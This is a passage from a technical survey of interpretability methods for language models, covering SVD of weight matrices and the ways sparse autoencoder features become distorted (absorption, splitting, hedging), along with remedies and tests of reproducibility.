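To test this, the researchers sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size. They then set one group at a time to zero in every matrix of one type in Pythia and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage, but in the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle. Starting with the vectors that have the largest singular values is therefore sensible, but stopping after 30 or 50 can leave out directions that are important for the model's predictions.

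The study also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning made little difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply, so the fine-tuned model depended on the corresponding directions. According to the published abstract, the smallest tenth of the singular values can be the third most influential group after fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning refines a model mainly through the directions with small singular values. Another possibility is that the earlier removal mattered less because fine-tuning repaired the damage.

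These measurements don't show that the small singular vectors are individual features. Principal components are perpendicular, like singular vectors, so they may also mix features. A matrix can also have learned something even if its singular values stay within the range expected of a random matrix. Those of Pythia's attention-output matrix (W_O) mostly did, but training could have changed the directions of its singular vectors without changing its singular values.

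### Cutting a matrix into blocks

Splitting a matrix into blocks and taking the SVD of each block can give more directions than a single SVD of the whole matrix. Manvi and Tajreen call their version tiled SVD and usually use blocks of 512 columns. The MLP output matrix in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 columns and a 2,304-dimensional output space, so a single SVD gives at most 2,304 output directions. Splitting the matrix into 18 blocks can give four times as many, and directions from different blocks don't have to be perpendicular.

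At layer 6, each block direction carried on average 10.7 per cent of the MLP's output on real text, compared with 1.6 per cent for each singular vector of the whole matrix, after subtracting the share for a random direction from both. The gap disappeared in the last layer, where both averages were 1.3 per cent. As at layer 12, overlap between block directions can inflate their average.

For the attention-output matrix, a second test in the same paper makes a fairer comparison possible. It measures how much of the output a set of block directions can rebuild together, so overlap earns no extra credit. The paper compares the result only with random directions, but the total for singular vectors is easy to work out, because they are perpendicular and their shares simply add up. With the default settings there are eight directions of each kind:

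| Layer | Average share per block direction | Average share per singular vector | All eight block directions | All eight singular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.2% | 8.0% | 62% | 64% |
| 6 | 34.6% | 9.7% | 79% | 78% |
| 12 | 20.2% | 9.0% | 76% | 72% |
| 25 | 14.6% | 5.5% | 43% | 44% |

Block directions look two to four times better on average, but the two sets account for about the same amount of output. The results therefore don't show that the whole-matrix SVD is a poor summary of what this matrix does, although Manvi and Tajreen concluded that it is.

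The choice of blocks is also somewhat arbitrary. In an attention-output matrix, each block of 512 columns covers two of Gemma's heads, which is at least a meaningful unit. In an MLP, the columns correspond to neurons, and shuffling the neurons would not change the model's behaviour. But it would put different neurons in each block, so the SVD would return different directions.

The study covers only one model and a small sample of Wikipedia text. Manvi and Tajreen did not label their directions with meanings, and they don't claim their method can replace SAEs for finding concepts. Their measure shows which directions carry a lot of output, but such a direction could still mix several features.

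### The activation function

An MLP applies an activation function to each neuron after the input matrix, and an SVD of that matrix ignores this step. In the earlier example of three features at the corners of a triangle, suppose each of three ReLU neurons has one of the feature directions as its input weights. When a single feature is active, only its own neuron fires, so the layer separates the three features perfectly. But the input matrix has two equal singular values, both about 1.22, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as its input singular vectors, and the SVD does not single out the three feature directions.

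The singular vectors of an MLP matrix can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't. Suppose e₁ and e₂ in the matrix W = 2e₁f₁ᵀ + e₂f₂ᵀ stand for two ReLU neurons. If we halve the first neuron's input weights and bias and double its output weights, the MLP computes the same function. But both input strengths are now 1, so the top singular vector moves from almost exactly f₁ to halfway between f₁ and f₂. Weight decay limits such rescaling during training, because the total squared weight is smallest when a neuron's input and output weights are about equal in size. In GPT-2, rescaling doesn't preserve the function exactly, because the activation function is smoother than ReLU. Attention heads don't have this problem, because such rescaling cancels out in the QK and OV matrices.

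Gemma's MLPs also multiply each neuron's value by a gate, a number that a separate matrix computes from the same input. Manvi and Tajreen found that the singular directions of the input matrix alone failed their tests because those directions ignore the gate. The directions passed when they multiplied each neuron's input weights by its average gate value before taking the SVD, though they also set lower pass marks for this case. Computing the averages requires running the model on text, so the method no longer uses only the weights. An average also can't represent a neuron whose gate is open for one input and closed for another.

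The detector-effector units in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* decompose each MLP matrix exactly, but not the whole layer. Millidge accepted this limit in 2022. He expected linear methods to find the information that is relatively easy to get, and argued that these methods suit the residual stream because components read from it and write to it through linear maps.

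## How sparsity training distorts features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids the main limits of the SVD. But many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, and training favours the ones that need few active latents. An SAE therefore finds a model's features only if the sparsest description of the activations is also the one the model uses.

Sparsity training can recover features perfectly when they occur independently. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from four perpendicular features that occurred independently, and an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that one feature occurred only when another was present. The SAE learned incorrect latents for those two features but still recovered the other two. This kind of dependence is common in text. For example, every comma is a punctuation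 mark, and the word "short" always starts with S.

### Splitting

In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one general latent with several narrower ones. Suppose a model represents each punctuation mark as the sum of a shared punctuation direction and a direction specific to that mark. An SAE with room for only one punctuation latent will learn something close to the shared direction. With room for three, it can learn separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, each pointing along the sum for its mark. Each mark then needs only one active latent, whereas a dictionary that also kept a general punctuation latent would need two and would reconstruct the activations no better.

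As Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, the general concept is then missing from the dictionary even though the model may still use it. Its direction survives only as a component of the three specific ones. They also cite work by Leask and colleagues, who doubled the size of a dictionary and found that only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest were sparser versions of concepts the smaller dictionary already had. (Decomposing a model's weights reportedly causes less splitting.)

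Some splits are harmless. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l. They regard such splits as "not necessarily problematic", because both latents are easy to find and either way of dividing the tokens may be useful.

### Absorption

Absorption is incomplete feature splitting. The general latent remains, but it does not activate on some inputs where a more specific latent represents its direction instead.

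Suppose feature 2 occurs only when feature 1 does. Feature 1 occurs alone on 20 per cent of inputs, both occur on 10 per cent, and neither occurs on the rest. Their directions, f₁ and f₂, are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when present. A faithful dictionary has one latent along f₁ and one along f₂. An absorbed dictionary has one along f₁ and one along the sum f₁ + f₂, scaled to length 1. Both rebuild every activation exactly, but they use their latents differently:

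| Input | Share of inputs | Latent activations, faithful | Latent activations, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 10% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Average number of active latents | | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) | | 0.4 | 0.34 |

The value 1.41 is the length of f₁ + f₂. When decoder directions have unit length, the latents' activations on an input must add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild. The absorbed dictionary reaches this minimum on every input, so no dictionary that rebuilds the activations exactly can have a lower L1 penalty.

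To activate when only feature 1 is present but not when both features are, the general latent needs an encoder direction of f₁ − f₂, which gives 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Its decoder direction is still exactly f₁, so someone who looked only at the decoder would conclude that the SAE had found feature 1. A gap between the encoder and decoder directions may be a sign of absorption, but overlap between features also causes such gaps without absorption.

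Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result without fixing the length of the decoder directions, and the penalty then falls to 0.3. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove it for unit-length directions and extend the argument to TopK SAEs. There, an absorbed dictionary uses one of the k active latents where a faithful one uses two, so the SAE can use the spare latent to reduce its error on something else.

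Unlike the features in the example, features in real data vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary, its latent stayed weakly active, at 0.22, on inputs where both features had strength 1. It was inactive when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. The merged direction contains the two features in a fixed ratio, and the general latent makes up any shortfall in the general feature. The dependence does not have to be strict either. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent still dropped from 1 to 0.67 whenever both were present.

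Training may also fail to find the dictionary with the lowest loss. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 SAE training runs in which no latent merged two features in the predicted way and no SAE recovered every feature, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect throughout. The derivation therefore shows which dictionary minimizes the loss, but it can't predict what a particular training run will produce.

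*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for a different distortion, in which a general latent replaces the specific ones. Suppose k related features are active together, such as apple, banana and pear, and each differs from the shared fruit direction by a vector of length α. Representing them separately takes k latents. Using only the shared direction takes one latent but adds an error of α² for each feature, so it gives a lower total loss when the penalty per active latent exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For two features with α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5. A large enough sparsity penalty can therefore remove detail as well as generality.

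### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B with a task whose answers are easy to check. The prompt gives a few words with their first letters, and the model has to give the first letter of another word, such as "dog". The researchers used the activations at that word to train a linear probe for each letter, a classifier that uses a single direction. For each probe, they then found the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, no SAE's latents classified letters as well as the probes did. The sparsest SAEs tended to have letter latents that were usually right when active but missed many words.

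In an SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", which the model can spell. Latent 1085 is active on variants of "short". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it is about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is on tokens that start with S, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

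The researchers then set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the others. Zeroing latent 1085 had a far larger effect than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the S probe's direction from latent 1085 before zeroing it. This is strong evidence that the "short" latent carries the information about the letter S, and that the model uses that information.

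To count such cases automatically, they proceeded in four steps:

1. They found the main latents for each letter by training a probe on the best latent, then the best two, and so on, for as long as each addition clearly improved the classification.
2. They collected tokens on which all of these latents were silent but the ordinary probe still detected the letter.
3. They estimated the effect of removing each active latent on these tokens.
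4. They counted a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect was clearly ahead of the next one and pointed slightly towards the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens on which the probe correctly detects the letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own SAEs for small Llama and Qwen models. The rate rose with dictionary width and sparsity. They consider their measure conservative because it misses latents that are only weakened and cases where several latents share the letter direction. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because attention has by then moved the letter information to a later token. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, adds ways to count partial and shared absorption.

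Bussmann and colleagues later measured a rate of 0.49 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports average scores of 36 and 33 per cent for SAEs at layers 10 and 14. Skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output, scored 29 and 25 per cent. These differences are smaller than the uncertainties, which range from 13 to 20 points.

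First letters are close to a worst case for absorption, since any latent for a single token implies a first letter. We can't infer from these rates how often a latent for deception, for example, would fail to activate on examples it should cover. But such failures would be hard to notice, because people usually inspect a latent by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, and absorbed cases don't appear among them.

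### Composition

Features can also merge when neither implies the other. In composition, an SAE learns a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". With ten colours and ten shapes, a faithful dictionary needs 20 latents, two of which are active for each coloured shape. A dictionary with a latent for every combination needs 100, but only one is active for each coloured shape.

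Composition therefore requires a wide dictionary. In the earlier example, if feature 2 sometimes occurred alone, latents along f₁ and f₁ + f₂ could not reconstruct it, because activations cannot be negative. An SAE with only two latents would have to keep the features separate to reconstruct every input exactly. With a third latent for the combination, it would need only one active latent per input. This lowers the average number of active latents more when the features occur together often, so a common pair is more likely to get its own latent than a rare one.

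Bussmann and colleagues estimate composition by taking the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and the most similar other one in the dictionary, then averaging across latents. "Red triangle" and "red circle" would have a similarity of 0.5 because they share "red", if all the underlying features were perpendicular and equally strong. This measure is indirect because a model's real features may overlap too. An SAE that recovered "cat" and "happy" correctly would score badly if the model stored them along similar directions.

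### Hedging

Making the dictionary narrower reduces splitting and absorption, but an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging*. Training to reduce reconstruction error causes this mixing, whereas the pressure towards sparsity causes absorption.

With the same two features as before, suppose the SAE has only one latent, whose encoder and decoder share a direction and have no biases. If the latent points along f₁, the average squared error is 0.1, because the SAE leaves out f₂ on a tenth of the inputs. Tilting the latent 22.5 degrees towards f₂ reduces the error to 0.059, the lowest possible. The latent then has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with f₁ and 0.38 with f₂, so it represents neither feature exactly, much as the top singular vector of a matrix blends two overlapping features. A stronger sparsity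 penalty does little to prevent this, because feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, and so adding some of feature 2 doesn't make the latent active on any more inputs.

In their toy models, Chanin and colleagues found that this mixing can happen even when features don't form a hierarchy. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for one picked up a negative component of the other. When they only tended to occur together, a high enough sparsity penalty could prevent the mixing. When they were independent, the latent was correct, but the SAE's constant vector picked up some of the feature that had no latent.

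One test for hedging in language model SAEs adds 64 latents to a trained SAE, continues training, and compares the old latents with those of a copy trained for equally long without the additions. If the old latents had been representing features that had no latents of their own, their decoder directions should change along the directions of the new latents. The test measures hedging as this change minus the change expected along random directions. In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much greater at 4,096 latents and below, but it did not fall to zero in any SAE.

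For example, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents learned to detect links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction detected "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links, so it had apparently been representing both the attribute and the links.

### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls. It reconstructs each activation several times from a single list of latents. The first reconstruction uses only the start of the list, each later one uses more of it, and the last uses all of it. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors, so the early latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can without the later ones.

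In the two-feature example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the latent for f₁. If that latent is inactive when both features are present, the full dictionary can still reconstruct the activation, but the smallest one reconstructs nothing, so its average error rises from 0.1 to 0.2. This increase can outweigh the gain in sparsity from absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with five nested dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents. At an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK, and its decoder directions were less similar to one another. But it explained slightly less of the variance of the activations (70 per cent instead of 72), and training took about 50 per cent longer.

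The same effect appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but it also had a general latent that still responded to both names.

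But the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow SAE, so hedging affects it too. In the example, its single latent has the lowest error when it tilts towards f₂. In their hedging study, Chanin and colleagues therefore describe Matryoshka SAEs as exchanging absorption for hedging. A low absorption rate doesn't rule out hedging, since a tilted latent can still be active on all the right words.

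Absorption adds a negative amount of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while hedging adds a positive amount. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two distortions cancel by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in training. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect latents. In Gemma 2 2B, the best setting for several tests gave each dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one, though higher weights did better on one test. No single set of weights can balance the distortions for every group of features, because the right weight depends on how often the features occur together.

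### Consistency penalties and trees

Jin and colleagues keep a single dictionary and add a penalty on pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, calculated over a whole batch of inputs. For each latent, they find the one with the most similar decoder direction and add

ρ²(‖z‖ + ‖z′‖)

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions (or zero if it is negative), and z and z′ are the lists of the two latents' activations across the batch. For a list, ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of squares.

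In a batch of 100 inputs from the two-feature example, the part in brackets is √30 + √10, or about 8.6, for the faithful dictionary and √20 + √20, or about 8.9, for the absorbed one. The sum over the batch therefore favours the faithful dictionary, whereas the L1 penalty favours the absorbed one. But the difference is small, and a partly absorbed dictionary would score lower than either, at about 8.3. Most of the preference for the faithful dictionary comes from the factor ρ², which is zero for the faithful dictionary, because its directions are perpendicular, and 0.5 for the absorbed one.

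On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this penalty reduced absorption and splitting below the levels of BatchTopK and of OrtSAE, an earlier method that pushes decoder directions apart, without worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption and splitting but reconstructed less well. Jin and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee, whose condition held in 88.1 per cent of the absorption pairs they checked. They acknowledge that their penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions really are similar. If two features in the model have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the penalty applies even to the correct dictionary.

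*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each specific latent has a parent and can be active only when the parent is. This rules out the absorbed dictionary in the example, in which the specific latent is active while the general one is not. During training, the method moves dead latents to parents that seem to have too few children.

In GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, slightly worse on composition, and better on reconstruction, but they had many dead latents. A tree also gives each latent only one parent, while features of text often belong to several categories. For example, "short" starts with S and is an adjective. If the parent of the "short" latent is the latent for words starting with S, nothing in the tree stops the "short" latent from absorbing the direction for adjectives.

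Cao and colleagues also found that activity alone does not reliably identify hierarchy. One latent for words about time, such as "today" and "weekdays", appeared to have a child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was weakly active on those words. The researchers therefore also require the parent's decoder direction to point towards the child's concept.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead changes the training data to disrupt the patterns of words that occur together, and reports less absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. None of these methods removes the problem completely. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that a nested structure does not guarantee that separate training runs find the same features.

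### Is an absorbed dictionary wrong?

A dictionary with absorption can still reconstruct the activations exactly, so it has lost no information. The decoder direction of the "short" latent includes the S direction, and a researcher who summed the contributions of all active latents along the S direction would detect the feature correctly. On this view, the mistake is to treat one latent as a complete detector for a feature.

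A stronger reply is that the absorbed dictionary may be the correct one. In the two-feature example, the model produces only the activations 0, f₁ and f₁ + f₂. We can describe these equally well with a general feature (f₁) and an addition to it (f₂), or with two separate features (f₁ and f₁ + f₂) that never occur together. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs, so the inputs that activate a latent form a concept whether or not people have a word for it. "Starts with S, except for 'short'" sounds arbitrary to us, but a model's categories don't have to match ours.

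To decide between the descriptions, we have to look at how the model uses the activations. If later layers read the first letter along the same direction for "short" as for other words, then "starts with S" is a feature the model uses on all of them. Chanin and colleagues trained their probe on many words, and removing its direction from the "short" latent was enough to eliminate that latent's effect on the answer. This suggests that later layers do read the first letter along a shared direction, so the faithful description fits the model better for first letters.

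The holes also depend on the width and sparsity of the SAE, although the model stays the same. The model could treat "short" as an exception, but then the exception should not disappear when a researcher trains a smaller SAE. For many other features, nobody has run a comparable test, and some narrow latents may well match how the model divides up its inputs. It is safest to treat a latent's activation as evidence that a feature is present, and to be much more cautious about inferring from its inactivity that the feature is absent.

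## Whether a sparse autoencoder finds the model's own features

If a direction in an SAE's dictionary belongs to the language model, it should still appear after changes that don't affect the model, such as giving the SAE new starting weights or a different dictionary width. It should also disappear when researchers replace the model with one that has random weights. SAEs pass only some of these tests.

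### Changing the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

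Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. The cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 was fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of 45 degrees, but it is far above chance. In 768 dimensions, the best match among 32,768 random directions has a similarity of only about 0.15.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, the share of latents found in only one SAE fell from 58 to about 35 per cent. The trend suggested that some would stay unique however many SAEs they trained. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also told them that all the Gemma Scope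 SAEs started from the same seed, so agreement among them may overstate how repeatable their latents are.

A larger experiment gives a more favourable picture. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. This test compared only decoder directions, and the dictionaries were narrower, which Paulo and Belrose had also found to increase agreement. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and a tenth reappeared in at most 5 per cent. These shares depend heavily on the type of SAE:

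| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents in nearly all other runs | Latents in almost none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The ReLU SAEs are the most repeatable, but they need 91 active latents to explain as much variance as a TopK SAE does with 32. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents in the TopK SAEs until it levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

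The stable latents also matter more than their share of the dictionary suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number of unstable latents more than made up for their lower activity, since stable latents were active only about 2.4 times as often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings over three times as often as descriptions of stable latents, which more often concerned phrases and broader meanings.

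Some latents may be unstable because several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, rather than because of noise. The earlier example of three directions at the corners of a triangle shows how this could happen. Any point in the plane is a sum of at most two of those directions with positive strengths. If a model's activations are spread evenly around a circle in that plane, turning all three directions by 60 degrees gives an equally good dictionary. Autoencoders trained with different seeds could therefore find the same plane but different directions within it. Each turned direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its closest original direction, so the test would count all three as unshared.

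Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. They planted 80 ordinary features in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every SAE, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable directions were concentrated in about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones. Subspaces that large would overlap a good deal by chance. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE gives better evidence, because it recognised them almost as well in another. This still doesn't show that every unstable latent arises in the same way.

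*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives conditions under which each combination of active latents in one SAE must correspond to a single combination in another. Its proof uses k tokens that all activate exactly the same k latents. Ordinary text may rarely contain such a set of tokens when k is 64.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a more repeatable dictionary by pooling the latents of several SAEs, dropping near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly training the result. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. However, some of its latents drifted towards less repeatable directions during training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

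A method can return the same directions on every run even if they aren't the model's own features. The SVD gives the same singular vectors every time unless singular values tie, but when two features overlap, it returns the same mixture of them. SAEs trained with different seeds may also all converge on a dictionary with feature absorption, if that dictionary has the lowest loss.

### Changing the width

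In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if its units don't break down into simpler ones. They tested completeness and atomicity on eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 small.

Their first method, stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. The reconstruction improves if the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and gets worse if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because the stitched SAE then counts it twice. When it gets worse, the researchers instead replace the corresponding latents in the smaller SAE with the new one. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE mostly carried new information.

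Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, which had 768. One of these responded to "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger SAE's. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information, and its latents were not just coarser versions of the larger SAE's.

The larger SAEs did more than add features missing from the smaller ones. Some of their latents resembled several smaller-SAE latents at once, as if they were compounds. To take these apart, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents, and about four were active for each of the 49,152 directions it was given. The direction for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting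 with a capital E.

In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent's own description out of five. It was right 73 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing the meta-latents with their closest matches in an ordinary SAE and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE only slightly worse.

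This is good evidence that the directions in a wide dictionary share components, but weaker evidence that the model has no Einstein feature. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance of the decoder directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The model's own features may also overlap, so "Einstein" could share a component with "scientist" and still be one of the model's features.

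Leask and colleagues suggest trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise treat an SAE as a decomposition that is useful in practice. This is reasonable for many purposes, since a latent that reliably detects insults is useful even if another SAE would divide insults into three kinds. But it doesn't justify claims that a model lacks a feature. Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and so confirm, for example, that it will never lie. If about a third of an SAE's latents appear in none of eight others, the lack of a deception latent in one SAE is weak evidence that the model has no deception feature.

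Practical uses also need latents to respond consistently when someone rewords a sentence. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for single-word synonym changes that would disturb the 20 most active latents. In the worst cases they found, about 11 of the 20 stayed the same in GPT-2, averaged across layers, compared with 17 or 18 in Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 also changed its next-token prediction for 21 per cent of such rewordings, so the SAE isn't responsible for all of the change in latents.

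### A model with random weights

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it should not find learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. In a third, they used the models' weights from before training. As a control, they ran the trained model with a fresh random embedding for each occurrence of a token, so that no token had a consistent representation.

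For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents from examples and used the descriptions to judge which marked tokens would activate them. In the larger models, the scores for random and trained transformers were similar, while the control's scores were close to chance. The random versions of the smallest model scored noticeably lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated random from trained one-layer models.

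These scores measure how well a description predicts when a latent is active, not whether the model learned the property or uses it. A random transformer still receives a consistent vector for each token, so an SAE can have latents that respond to only one token, which are very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues point out that random weights can also preserve superposition. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by any matrix gives a sum of a few new directions. The SAE may therefore be describing structure that is really present in the random network's activations but comes from the text.

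Heap and colleagues say explicitly that the result does not rule out SAEs finding more in trained models than in random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Latents also reappear across seeds less often in random models. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, very few latents reappeared, although many still had good descriptions. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence on its own, but considerably stronger when the latent also reappears across seeds and affects the model's output in the expected way.

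Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the SAE's directions close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. This is a more direct problem for the metrics because the model was normal and the SAEs had barely learned their directions.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

If each of a model's activations were a sum of a few directions, a wide enough SAE should reconstruct them almost perfectly. SAEs still leave some error, and Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that this error has a good deal of structure. They took existing SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted a linear map from the activation to the error for each SAE on 150,000 tokens, and tested it on another 97,000.

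The error had patterns that random noise would not show. Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance. The error's size was easier to predict, with 70 to 95 per cent of the variance explained in most cases. Larger SAEs also made large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues divide the error into the part that this map predicts and a nonlinear remainder. The linear part shrinks as the dictionary grows, as we would expect if it contained features that the SAE had not yet learned. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant across dictionary sizes at a given sparsity, so if that trend continues, a larger dictionary will not remove it.

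The researchers also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its latents were slightly less interpretable. A stronger search for the best combination of the original SAE's latents barely reduced the nonlinear error, so a weak encoder is not the main cause. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

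These results fit the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis. They show that even a wide dictionary with interpretable latents can leave out information that the model uses. They don't show what the nonlinear part contains, and the difference between the two new SAEs is small.

### Latents that are active much of the time

Most SAEs learn some latents that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and a few active on about half. Researchers had suspected that these dense latents were a side effect of training, and some had tried to remove them with extra penalties. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that dense latents reflect the model itself.

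To test this, they took an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. The results were the same with a dictionary twice as large. So dense latents depend on something specific in the residual stream, and training wouldn't produce them on just any data.

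Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. This makes sense for a quantity that can be positive or negative, because the SAE needs one latent for each sign. Some of these latents are plainly useful for predicting text, such as those that track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph and those that promote next tokens with a particular first letter.

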